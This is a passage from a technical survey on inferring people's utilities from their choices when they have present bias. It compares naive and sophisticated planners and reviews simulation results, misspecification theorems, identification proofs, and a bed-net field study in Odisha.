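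Sometimes, when the learner assumes the wrong type, no value of β fits the person's choices. Suppose the learner knows the films' values, mistakes a sophisticate for a naif, and sees the person write the report in week 2. A naif would wait in week 1 only if β were below 0.6, and would write in week 2 only if β were at least 0.625. Similarly, a naif uses the coupon in week 3, but a sophisticate would do that only if β were both above 0.625 and no more than 0.615. In these cases, the learner can tell that something is wrong with its model. If the model includes softmax noise, however, no choice is impossible, and the learner may infer that the person is erratic.

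Assuming the wrong type can also make the learner overestimate utilities. In the earlier example, a sophisticate with two tickets for films worth 6, 11 and 21 skips the first film to avoid missing the last. A naif with β = 1/2 would skip the first film only if both later films were worth more than 12, so a learner that assumed naivety would overvalue the second film. A learner that assumed no bias would do better, because it would infer only that both later films are worth at least 6.

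More data does not correct these errors. Suppose a naif puts off many reports like the one above, making softmax choices with α = 1, and planners expect their later selves to make no errors. A learner that knows everything except the last film's value, and wrongly assumes the naif is sophisticated, will settle on a value of about 10. This is closer to 13 than the noise-free estimate was, but seeing more reports will not bring it any closer.

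### Simulated naifs and sophisticates

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) ran an early simulation of reward inference from both types. Their demonstrators moved around random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators discounted rewards hyperbolically, following Evans and colleagues, and a small reward on the way to a large one could be a temptation, like the donut shop.

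The learner inferred the rewards from the demonstrator's behavior. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured the true reward the plan earned as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Learner assumes optimal choices | Learner assumes noise but no bias | Learner studies the demonstrator first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
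| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Noisy and sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 |

Without noise, assuming that choices were optimal lowered the learner's score very little. Shah and colleagues suggest that the learner can identify the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it, and a plan that goes there and stays will score well. The measure is therefore lenient, because a learner could badly misjudge the other six squares, including the tempting one, and lose almost nothing.

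When the present-biased demonstrators were also noisy, the same assumption cut the score to roughly half the maximum. A learner that allows for no mistakes has to treat every slip as deliberate. Present bias was not the main cause, because the score was far lower, at 8.5, for a noisy demonstrator with no other bias. The middle column better shows the effect of ignoring present bias. A learner that expected only noise scored 90.7 when noise was the only problem, but 77.3 for the noisy naif and 74.5 for the noisy sophisticate.

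The learner in the last column first trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator did, using 7,000 examples of the demonstrator's behavior in grids with known rewards. These examples showed how this demonstrator responded to temptation and how often they made mistakes. The learner then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids.

No learner in this experiment treated a naive planner as sophisticated, or the reverse. The results therefore show what goes wrong when a learner ignores present bias, but not when it recognizes the bias and misjudges the person's foresight.

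In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated many kinds of bias in small random environments and measured how much probability the learner ended up giving to the true utilities. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behavior and kept its prior. But a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed only noise.

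Some simulated people were short-sighted because they looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, and others because they discounted the future too heavily. A learner that mistook one kind for the other still did better than one that assumed only noise. The table of film values above shows the same pattern, but the two-ticket example is an exception. Chan and colleagues did not test naifs and sophisticates, and their version of hyperbolic discounting uses one value function for both preferences and forecasts, so it cannot represent a mistaken forecast.

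They also found that a bias can make behavior more informative if the learner models it correctly. In the coupon example, suppose the learner knows the first three films' values but not the fourth. If someone with no present bias waits until week 4, the learner can infer only that the last film is worth more than 8. If a naif waits in week 2 and goes in week 3, the learner can infer that the last film is worth between 10 and 16. A learner that assumes the wrong type therefore also loses the extra information the bias provides.

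### Can a small error in the model do great harm?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether an almost correct model leads to almost correct utilities. Two groups of researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the discount factor can have very bad results. They explain this with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. Suppose going straight is worth 1. In one version, the stop has a reward of 0. In another, it has a reward of −180 now and 200 one period later. For a person with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the stop is worth 0 in both versions, because 0.9 × 200 = 180. The person therefore behaves the same way in both, and a learner cannot tell which version is true. At δ = 0.91, however,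 the stop is worth 2 in the second version, so stopping becomes the better choice.

We can make the two amounts as large as we like, so the discount factors can be arbitrarily close. Skalse and Abate measure error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true utilities rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated utility functions score about 0.5. If the discount factor is wrong at all, we cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. This applies to the standard models and to any other model that cannot distinguish between pairs like the one above.

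The same arithmetic applies to present bias. With δ = 1, a cost of 100 now and a benefit of 200 next period have a net value of 0 at β = 0.5 and 2 at β = 0.51.

The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) showed that the discount factor must be exactly right to guarantee the right optimal plans. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct value would give nearly correct rankings, but the later theorem shows that this is not always true. By contrast, a softmax learner can be completely wrong about α and still rank plans correctly, because a wrong α only multiplies all the inferred utilities by the same number.

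Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, as with steering, there could always be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but whose utilities are very different from those the learner infers. To construct this person, they slightly change the predicted behavior at exactly the actions the learner happened to record. They consider it unlikely that a real person's deviations from the model would fall on exactly those actions.

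Their main theorem gives conditions that exclude it. Let θ be the true utilities, written as a list of numbers, and θ′ the learner's estimate. Then

expected squared distance between θ′ and θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the person's actual ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted probability. As the model improves, D and the largest possible error both shrink.

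The theorem assumes that a single set of utilities fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the utilities, bends downward everywhere by at least an amount c. So if an action becomes less likely as some utility rises, it cannot become more likely again as that utility rises further.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D when only the discount factor is wrong. If the person uses δ and the learner assumes δ′, then

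D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest utility) × |δ′ − δ| / [(1 − δ′)(1 − δ)].

This limit goes to zero as δ′ approaches δ, but it can be very loose. With two actions, utilities no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 4.4. If D were that large, the model would typically give the person's actions about one eightieth of their actual probability.

Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In simulated grids, they gave the demonstrator too low a discount factor, and the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with D. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as its model came closer to the imitated behavior.

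### Why the two results do not conflict

Both theorems are correct, but they describe different learning problems. In the example of the stop, suppose the learner knows that stopping costs 180, wrongly assumes δ = 0.91, and infers from the person's choice frequencies that the stop is worth 0. It then estimates the benefit at 180/0.91, or about 197.8, which is only 1 percent below the true 200. Hong and colleagues describe this kind of stability, and in each of their experiments the learner had only one number to estimate.

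If the learner knows neither the cost nor the benefit, a cost of 180 with a benefit of 200 fits no better than a cost of 1,800 with a benefit of 2,000, or than no cost and no benefit. Hong and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming a single best fit. Skalse and Abate object that real data usually violate this assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two lists of utilities. If we double all of a person's utilities, the distance may be large, but the person still wants the same things. Two lists of very small utilities can be close together yet rank every plan in opposite order.

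Skalse and Abate's theorem is about the worst case among all conceivable utilities. They point out that restricting which utilities are possible may remove the problem. For instance, if only one event in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor has no effect on which plan is best. A learner that knows how much effort exercise takes and wants to estimate its benefit can therefore tolerate a slightly wrong δ, but this isn't guaranteed if the learner has to estimate both.

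Neither result makes it safe to confuse naifs with sophisticates. The two types can have identical utilities and discounting and still make opposite choices, so the error in the model need not be small. A sophisticate can also violate log-concavity. In the report example, let the first three films be worth 3, 5 and 8, and vary the value of the last. With β = 1/2, α = 1, and no errors expected later, a sophisticate's probability of writing in week 1 is:

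| Value of the last film | Film they expect to miss if they wait | Probability of writing in week 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | the last, worth 9 | 82% |
| 13 | the second, worth 5 | 38% |
| 17 | the third, worth 8 | 73% |

As the last film gets better, the sophisticate becomes less likely to write in week 1, and then more likely again. When the film is worth 9, they expect that if they don't write now they will keep waiting until the end, so they have a reason to write in week 1. At 13, they can wait because they expect to write in week 2. At 17, they would write in week 3, which tempts them to wait in week 2, so they again have a reason to write in week 1. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample from a small grid, where moving up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between. Their guarantee does not cover a sophisticate like this one, even if the learner's model is almost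 right.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another guarantee, which fails for a related reason. It considers people whose behavior fits slightly wrong utilities, perhaps because they misunderstand the task. If the same wrong utilities explain what a person does in every environment, the inferred utilities work about as well in new environments as the person's own behavior does. A sophisticate does not meet this condition. When they use the coupon in week 1, a learner that assumes no bias must conclude that no later film is worth more than 3. But if they are away on the second Saturday, they wait for the third film, and the learner must conclude that some later film is worth more than 3.

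### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the standard softmax model and estimate α from the data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people with several biases. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen to them, estimating α did about as badly as fixing it, and both methods did worse as the bias grew. Naivety is also a form of optimism, though about oneself, so there is little reason to expect that estimating α would correct for it.

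A learner can instead average over planner types, as Evans and colleagues do with their joint posterior. Suppose the learner knows that β = 1/2 and that the first film is worth 3. It considers naive and sophisticated planners equally likely, and every value from 0 to 20 equally likely for each of the other films. Under these assumptions, a naif would use the coupon in week 1 about 2.7 percent of the time, and a sophisticate about 5.6 percent. After seeing someone use it in week 1, the learner assigns a probability of about two thirds to the person being sophisticated, and 35 percent to some film being worth more than 6. A learner certain that the person was naive would rule out any film being worth more than 6.

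Averaging over a list of types works only if the list includes the person's true type. Someone with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.62 writes the report in week 1, which neither a naif nor a sophisticate with the same β and utilities would do. The learner should therefore average over a range of β̂, but then its conclusions depend more on its prior.

Learning how the person plans removes the need for a list of planner types, and it gave the best results in the simulation by Shah and colleagues. It requires many tasks in which the learner already knows what the person wants, and it assumes that the person plans the same way in later tasks. This may be reasonable for two similar grids, but Cerrone and colleagues warn against assuming that a person plans the same way even across choices about effort and choices about money.

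Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the planner without known rewards. They started the network as an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. This method scored 75.8 percent for the noisy naif and 77.0 percent for the noisy sophisticate, about the same as assuming noise and no bias. Without the optimal starting point, the score fell to about 3 percent. The learner cannot tell from behavior alone whether someone is pursuing a goal or pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible, so it needs some reason to favor the first explanation.

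The neural network introduced errors of its own because it only approximated planning. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 and the learned one 86.9. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between learning everything and assuming everything. One could follow this advice by keeping the exact two-step model of forecast and choice, and using the tasks with known rewards to estimate only β, β̂ and α. This would need far less data than training a network, but it would fail if the person's bias took some other form.

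The learner can also look for situations in which naifs and sophisticates behave alike. In the cinema example, if the person is away on the second Saturday, both types use the coupon in week 3 and write the report in week 1. With β = 1/2 and the first film worth 3, a learner that assumes naivety correctly infers from the coupon's use in week 3 that the third or fourth film is worth more than 6, and one that assumes sophistication correctly infers that the third is.

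A binding choice achieves the same thing more generally. If the person must choose in week 1 between the first film and a reserved seat at the last, both types make the same comparison, so a learner that knows β can estimate how much the person values the film even if it assumes the wrong type. But it cannot predict what the person will do without a reservation.

Varied situations are useful too. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if a learner observes someone in sufficiently different environments, the rewards it infers will transfer to new environments, even if it cannot identify those rewards completely. Variety can also expose a wrong planner type by leading the learner to contradictory conclusions. A learner that assumes naivety infers from the original coupon task that no film is worth more than 6, but infers from the version without the second Saturday that at least one film is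 worth more than 6.

Some systems already choose environments automatically. *CRED* (2026) searches for environments in which the learner would learn most about a person's utilities from their preference between two courses of action. The person compares complete courses of action, so they don't need to forecast their own later choices. But the method assumes softmax noise around consistent preferences, and it doesn't check whether a naif and a sophisticate would give the same answer in the environments it chooses.

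## What choices alone cannot reveal

A learner that does not know a person's planner type can remain uncertain and collect more data, but some questions cannot be answered with any amount of data. Economists call a parameter point-identified if unlimited data would determine its exact value, and set-identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. Choices alone may not narrow β, δ and β̂ at all unless the learner restricts what the utilities can be.

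### Any behavior fits any utilities

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) place no limits on how people plan and consider every possible rule that turns utilities into behavior. They prove that for any behavior and any utilities, some rule connects the two, because there is always a rule that produces that behavior whatever the utilities are. For example, a gym member who never goes may love exercise but follow a rule of staying home regardless of what they want.

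Such a rule looks contrived, so the learner might prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the utilities and the rule. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behavior itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
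- In each situation the person wants exactly the action they take, and never looks ahead.
- In each situation the person wants to avoid exactly the action they take, and always picks what they want least.

A realistic explanation has to describe how strong each bias is and when it applies, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to need a longer program. They give examples but no proof. Irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character, though such a language would be unreasonable.

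A learner that prefers simpler explanations still cannot distinguish a person's utilities from their opposite. Reversing the sign of every utility and assuming that the person pursues the reverse of what they value does not change their predicted behavior in any environment, so watching them in more environments does not help. The program that describes the person also becomes only slightly longer. If the learner cannot rule out any utilities, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, its loss under some utilities will be at least half of the worst possible loss.

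Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about planning or utilities that it cannot get from behavior. The quasi-hyperbolic model with softmax choice is one such assumption. It rules out the explanation that people pursue the opposite of what they value, but still allows the one that they want exactly what they do, in which case a gym member who never exercises dislikes exercise.

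### Every β and δ fits the same choice frequencies

Now suppose we tell the learner that the person is a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic planner. We also tell it how often the person chooses each action in each situation, how actions change the situation, and how passing circumstances vary (here, softmax with α = 1). The learner assumes that one action, such as staying home, always has a utility of 0. Abbring and colleagues prove that even then, for every pair of β and δ, exactly one set of utilities fits the choice frequencies perfectly. Rust, and later Magnac and Thesmar, had proved similar results for exponential discounting.

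The proof works backward from the last period, using the equation

ln[P(a)/P(0)] = u(a) + βδ·[W(a) − W(0)],

where action 0 is the one with zero utility, and W(a) is the expected value, without present bias, of the situation that action a leads to. For any β and δ, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. In the last period there is no future, so the log of the odds is the utility u(a).
2. These utilities determine how much each situation in the last period is worth.
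3. One period earlier, the learner knows everything in the equation except u(a), and finds it by subtraction.
4. The new utilities and the observed choice frequencies determine how much each situation in that period is worth. The learner then repeats step 3 for the period before.

Each step has exactly one answer, whatever the values of β and δ. Abbring and colleagues extend the result to problems with no last period, provided δ is below 1 and people behave the same way in every period.

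For example, suppose a person decides each week for three weeks whether to exercise, and is fit in any week after one in which they exercised. They exercise 80 percent of the time when fit and 50 percent when unfit. In week 3, exercising therefore has a utility of 1.39 when they are fit and 0 when they are unfit, and being fit is worth 0.92 more than being unfit. In week 2, an unfit person exercises half the time, so the utility of exercising and the discounted benefit of being fit must add up to zero. The utility of exercising is therefore −0.92 if they do not discount and −0.46 if they give the following week half weight.

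The table shows the utility of exercising for an unfit person under four different assumptions. All four predict exactly the same choices.

| Assumed planner | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting (β = 1, δ = 1) | −0.916 | −0.916 | 0 |
| Impatient but consistent (β = 1, δ = 0.5) | −0.458 | −0.458 | 0 |
| Sophisticated (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | −0.527 | −0.458 | 0 |
| Naive (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | −0.522 | −0.458 | 0 |

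The naif and the sophisticate differ by only 0.005, in week 1. Even a learner with good independent information about how unpleasant exercise is could hardly tell them apart.

The proof by Abbring and colleagues does not cover naifs. But if there is a last period, the learner can calculate a naif's forecast from the utilities it has already found for later periods. The steps of the proof then work for any β̂.

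The learner cannot use these data to check whether staying home has a utility of 0 for both fit and unfit people. Some of its predictions about how people would respond to a change depend on that assumption.

### When the only record is a completion date

The exercise example allowed utilities to change from week to week. A learner might hope to do better with a task whose payoffs vary at random but always come from the same distribution. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies a task that a person can do once before a deadline, possibly with a penalty for missing it. Each period, the person sees the payoff from doing the task in that period, which may be a cost or a benefit, and decides whether to do it or wait. The learner knows the exact probability that the person does the task in each period if they have not already done it, but not the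 distribution of payoffs.

This completion rate never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person is biased, because people accept less convenient days as they have fewer days left to choose from. Heidhues and Strack prove that if the person is sophisticated, any completion rates that never fall and lie strictly between 0 and 1 are compatible with any β and δ. The same holds for a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty.

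A two-period example shows how this can happen. Suppose δ = 1, and missing the deadline brings a penalty of 10 one period later. In each period, the task's cost is low 50 percent of the time, medium 30 percent and high 20 percent. The person does the task in period 1 half the time. If it is undone in period 2, they do it then 80 percent of the time.

| Assumed planner | Low, medium and high costs | Highest cost they accept in period 1 | Highest cost they accept in period 2 |
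|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 0, 6, 12 | 3.80 | 10 |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 0, 3, 6 | 1.45 | 5 |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 0, 3, 6 | 1.05 | 5 |

Someone with no present bias expects waiting to cost 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.8, so they act in period 1 only if the cost is low, and in period 2 if it is low or medium. A present-biased person behaves the same way if every cost is half as large. The naif wrongly expects to accept even the high cost in period 2, which slightly lowers the expected cost of waiting, but not enough to change their choices.

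Heidhues and Strack construct a payoff distribution for a sophisticate facing any number of periods. Most of the possible payoffs equal the person's cutoffs, and each cutoff is the highest payoff they would turn down in one of the periods. The rise in the completion rate between two periods gives the probability of each payoff, and a series of linear equations gives the payoffs themselves.

The proof for naifs starts from a guess at the cutoffs and builds a payoff distribution that produces the observed completion rates. It then calculates the cutoffs that a naif facing this distribution would actually use. Higher guesses lead to better payoffs, which make waiting more attractive to a naif, so higher guesses always lead to higher calculated cutoffs. Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some guess equals the cutoffs calculated from it. This argument does not carry over to partially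 naive people, because better payoffs can make waiting look worse to them.

### Mistaking convenience for procrastination

People can finish tasks just before the deadline without being present-biased, but a learner could easily take this common pattern as a sign of present bias. Heidhues and Strack compare two people who have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8 and a different distribution of costs. If the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each pays it with a probability of just over 73 percent, and their completion rates differ by at most half a percentage point on any day.

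A learner that assumes a particular distribution of payoffs can estimate β, but the estimate may reflect only the assumption. In another example, a person with no present bias (β = 1) has five periods to do a task, and every payoff within a certain range is equally likely. The learner knows the exact completion rates, the mean and variance of the payoffs, and that δ = 1. If it assumes that payoffs follow a normal distribution, it estimates β at 0.82. A logistic distribution, which softmax choice implies here, gives 0.76, and an extreme value distribution gives about 0.57.

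The mistake is hard to detect from the fit. A learner that tried four common distributions and chose the one that fit best would conclude that the person is naive with a β of 0.82. Estimates based on 30 or 60 periods are also well below 1. In a variant where the person really is naive, with β = 0.9, the estimates eventually get worse as the number of periods grows.

Asking whether the person would like an earlier deadline does not help in this setting. Even a present-biased sophisticate always prefers a later one, because it gives them more chances to find a convenient day.

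Present bias can be hard to distinguish from a different range of costs, even when a task has several deadlines and completion rates fall after each one and then rise again. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulate a task with a penalty of 20 for missing each of three deadlines, on days 20, 40 and 60. In their baseline, the person has no present bias and the cost of acting ranges up to about 1,500. If they add present bias by setting β to 0.8 and keep the same costs, the person completes the task more slowly. But if they also reduce the maximum cost to about 1,100, completion rates are almost the same as in the baseline.

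Heffetz and colleagues did not match the baseline exactly, so in principle a learner with enough data could tell the two people apart. But it would need the general form of the cost distribution, and even then the differences are probably too small to be useful. The completion rates of naive and sophisticated people with the same costs look identical on a graph.

### Asking what it is worth to wait

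The learner could also find out how much the person would pay in each period to be rid of the task, for example by offering to have someone else file their tax return immediately. If people wait because the task is much more burdensome in some periods than in others, the value of waiting should drop quickly as the deadline approaches and they have fewer chances left of an easier period, whereas it should drop more slowly if they are present-biased.

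In the two-period example, the highest cost the person would accept in period 1 would be 3.80 with no bias, 1.45 for the sophisticate and 1.05 for the naif. If the learner does not know how bad the penalty is, it can infer little from one such amount, because it could match the amount by scaling all the costs and the penalty by the same factor. If it does know, it can infer βδ from the highest cost the person would accept in the last period to escape the penalty.

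Heidhues and Strack derive the exact range of β and δ that fits such data for a sophisticated person who values small amounts of money in proportion to their size. In their example of the person with no present bias, a learner that knows δ = 1 and has five periods of data still cannot rule out any β from 0.82 to 1.28. With twenty periods, a learner that knows δ can narrow β to close to 1, but one that doesn't know δ cannot rule out a β of 0.84. They also explain how to extend the method numerically to partially naive people.

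They also caution that their negative results apply to this kind of task, and that present bias may still be why many people finish at the last minute.

### Utilities that remain open when the type is known

Even if the learner knows the planner type and the discount function, it may be unable to infer the utilities. Softmax choices depend only on differences in value, so reducing the value of every action in a situation by the same amount does not change the person's behavior there. To keep their earlier behavior the same too, we have to increase the reward for entering that situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under exponential discounting, choices determine the utilities except for changes of this kind, called potential shaping. Rawat and Rust describe this ambiguity as a basic problem for both economics and machine learning.

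Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding results for naive and sophisticated softmax planners in problems with a fixed maximum number of steps. Two utility functions lead to the same behavior exactly when the values they give to actions differ by an amount that depends only on the situation. For any choice of these amounts, the learner can work backward from the end to find utilities that produce them. For sophisticated planners, this relies on the convention that indifferent planners choose at random.

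In the gym example, buying a membership had a utility of −1, exercising −16, and the results +30, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Now suppose that joining also brings an immediate pleasure with a utility of +20 and a nuisance with a utility of −40 one period later, whether or not the member exercises. At the time of purchase the two cancel out, because the person gives the nuisance half weight. By the next period the nuisance is unavoidable, so it does not affect the decision whether to exercise. Naive and sophisticated people therefore behave as they did before. But for someone with no present bias, the value of joining and exercising falls from 13 to −7, so the best plan changes from joining to not joining.

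Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very common. Suppose the person discounts the future in one way, and the learner wants to predict or plan behavior under another. If the two discount functions give different weights to utility one period ahead, then whatever the true utilities are, some other utilities explain the observed behavior equally well but lead to different behavior under the new discounting. This holds in almost any environment, because it requires only that the person's actions affect the probability of at least one situation other than the end. If the weights differ only at a longer delay that can occur in the problem, Skalse and Abate prove only that this happens in at least one environment.

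In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the weight on utility one period ahead is βδ, and removing the present bias changes it to δ. A learner that watches a present-biased person and then plans for them as if β were 1 therefore always faces this ambiguity, unless it restricts the utilities. In the gym example, it could assume that going home has a utility of 0 for both members and non-members, which would rule out the pleasure and the nuisance.

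Both theorems require the discount functions to differ, so they do not cover the case where the learner has the right discount function but the wrong planner type.

The gym example shows that the ambiguity can matter then too. Suppose buying has a utility of 1, perhaps because the person is proud to belong, exercising has a utility of −12, and the results are worth 22. A naif values joining at 1 + 0.5 × (−12 + 22) = 6, the same as with the original utilities. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −12 + 0.5 × 22 = −1, which is also unchanged, so a learner watching a naif cannot tell the two sets of utilities apart. A sophisticate, however, knows that they will not exercise, so they would join if buying had a utility of 1 but not if it had the original utility of −1. If the naif came to foresee their own bias, the learner could not predict whether they would join again.

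### How utilities absorb time preferences

If the learner assumes that a person gives the future less weight, it can still explain the same choices by assuming that exercise or a task is less unpleasant. When any planning rule is allowed, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a change in the rule can compensate for any change in the utilities.

When several explanations predict the same choices, more records of those choices cannot distinguish between them. The learner needs other kinds of data or an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some observed variable changes an action's future value but not its present utility. In the three-week exercise example, a learner that knew exercise was equally unpleasant in weeks 1 and 2 could rule out both of the present-biased planners in the table.

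## Assumptions under which naivety and utility can both be recovered

An exclusion restriction can separate time preferences from utilities. Suppose two people find it equally tedious to treat a bed net with insecticide. One thinks treatment prevents malaria, and the other thinks it makes no difference. If neither cares about the future, they will treat their nets equally often. The more they care about it, the more their behavior will differ. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the belief does not affect the present utility of treating the net, so the learner cannot explain the difference in behavior by giving the two people different utilities.

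Other variables can play the same role. Abbring and colleagues use the prices of rival brands of margarine. A rival's price helps predict future prices, and so affects whether it is wise to get used to one brand, but it doesn't change what a shopper gets from a tub today.

An exclusion restriction can be wrong. If treating the net immediately relieves someone's fear of malaria, the belief affects present utility too, and the learner will overestimate how much that person cares about the future.

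### Working back through three periods

*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) proves what a learner can infer from such a variable when it observes three periods of choices. The proof assumes that the learner knows the distribution of the noise and the utility of one action in every situation. An example with made-up numbers illustrates the argument. People decide whether to buy a net in period 1, and owners decide whether to treat it in period 2. In period 3, people are either healthy or ill. Choices are softmax with α = 1, the noise comes from passing circumstances, and not treating the net has a utility of 0.

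1. Period 3 has no future, so choices reveal utilities directly. Suppose they imply that being healthy is worth 10 units more than being ill.
2. In period 2, some owners think that treatment lowers their risk of malaria by 50 percentage points, a benefit of 5 units, and half of them treat their nets. Others expect a benefit of 10 units, and 88 percent of them do. The log of the odds is 0 in the first group and 2 in the second. Five extra units of benefit therefore add 2 to the log odds, so βδ = 0.4. The immediate utility of treating a net must then be 0 − 0.4 × 5 = −2.
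3. In period 1, the learner compares how often people with different beliefs buy a net. Dividing the difference in log odds by βδ gives the difference in what owning a net is worth to them.

The value of a net in period 1 depends on two unknowns. The first is δ, because in period 1 people discount period 3 relative to period 2 by δ alone. The second is β̂δ, the discount factor they expect to use in period 2, which determines how often they expect to treat the net.

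For a sophisticate, β̂δ equals βδ, which the learner already knows to be 0.4. Sophisticates who expect a benefit of 5 know that they will treat the net half the time. Compared with people who expect no benefit, they lose 0.43 units of utility in period 2, because they take the trouble more often. They gain 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units in period 3. If their purchases show that a net is worth 1.57 units more to them, then

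1.57 = −0.43 + 2.5δ,

so δ = 0.8 and β = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The utility of buying a net follows by subtraction. A time-consistent person is simpler still, because β = 1 and period 2 already reveals δ.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* reaches a similar result for sophisticates by assuming that utilities stay the same from period to period. The learner then uses how choices change as the last period approaches. With three possible situations, it needs eight periods of data, or four if it also observes a variable with three values that people's actions do not affect.

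Both methods require a known noise distribution, so they are open to the error that Heidhues and Strack demonstrated, in which assuming the wrong distribution makes an unbiased person look present-biased.

### Why naifs are harder

For a naif, β̂δ equals δ, which the learner does not know yet. δ is still the only unknown, but it now affects both how naifs expect to behave and how much they value the result, so the equation is no longer linear and may have several solutions.

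Suppose one kind of net takes 2 units of effort to treat and brings a benefit of 5, while another takes 6 units and brings 10. A naif with δ = 0.4 and a naif with δ = 0.63 would both value the opportunity to treat the first net 0.57 units more than the opportunity to treat the second. If βδ is 0.3, the first naif has a β of 0.75 and the second a β of 0.48. Comparisons between other situations may rule out one of these pairs of β and δ, but are not guaranteed to.

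Mahajan and colleagues therefore derive bounds on δ and β for naifs by comparing the value people place on a situation in advance with the value implied by what they do once they are in it. The learner can get a single answer by assuming that the relationship has no such bends, though the data cannot confirm this. It can also assume that naifs have the same δ as sophisticates or time-consistent people, provided that the data include some of those people.

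For partially naive people, δ and β̂ are both unknown. In the example with one kind of net, the following planners would all make the same choices as each other if they all expected a benefit of 5, and also if they all expected none.

| Planner | δ | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Partially naive | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Sophisticated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Choices in periods 2 and 3 don't reveal β̂, because people then act on their actual bias and have no further decisions to forecast. If the learner knows δ from another source, it can divide βδ by δ to find β, and then infer β̂ from the purchases in period 1. Without knowing δ, Mahajan and colleagues can only describe the set of combinations of β, β̂ and δ that fit the choices.

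### A test for naivety

The learner can still find out whether someone is naive at all. It calculates δ as if the person were sophisticated, and repeats the calculation for people in different situations or with different beliefs. If the person is sophisticated, every calculation should give the same δ. The table shows this test for people with δ = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Planner | Implied δ, benefit of 5 | Implied δ, benefit of 10 |
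|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated (β̂ = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.75) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Naive (β̂ = 1) | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Naifs who expect a benefit of 5 think they will treat the net 88 percent of the time, but do so only 50 percent of the time. A learner that overlooks this mistake accounts for their eagerness to buy a net by raising its estimate of δ. Naifs who expect a benefit of 10 think they will almost always treat the net, and do so 88 percent of the time. Their mistake is smaller, so the estimate of δ is closer to the true value.

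Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the implied δ is constant exactly when β̂ = β. Time-consistent people also have a constant implied δ, but it equals the βδ from period 2, whereas a sophisticate's is higher.

This is a way to detect naivety without asking people what they expect to do. It is much less useful for estimating the degree of naivety, since the last two rows of the table are nearly the same. The implied δ could also vary because the learner assumed the wrong noise distribution, or because beliefs affect present utility after all.

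### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan and colleagues applied their model to 566 households in rural Odisha, an Indian state where malaria is widespread. In 2007 a microlender offered its clients treated nets on credit under two contracts. Under the first, a single net cost 173 rupees, about three and a half days' wages for a farm laborer. The net needed treating again after six and twelve months, for 15 rupees each time. The second contract cost 203 rupees and covered the net and both treatments. About half of the households bought nets, and the buyers split almost equally between the two contracts.

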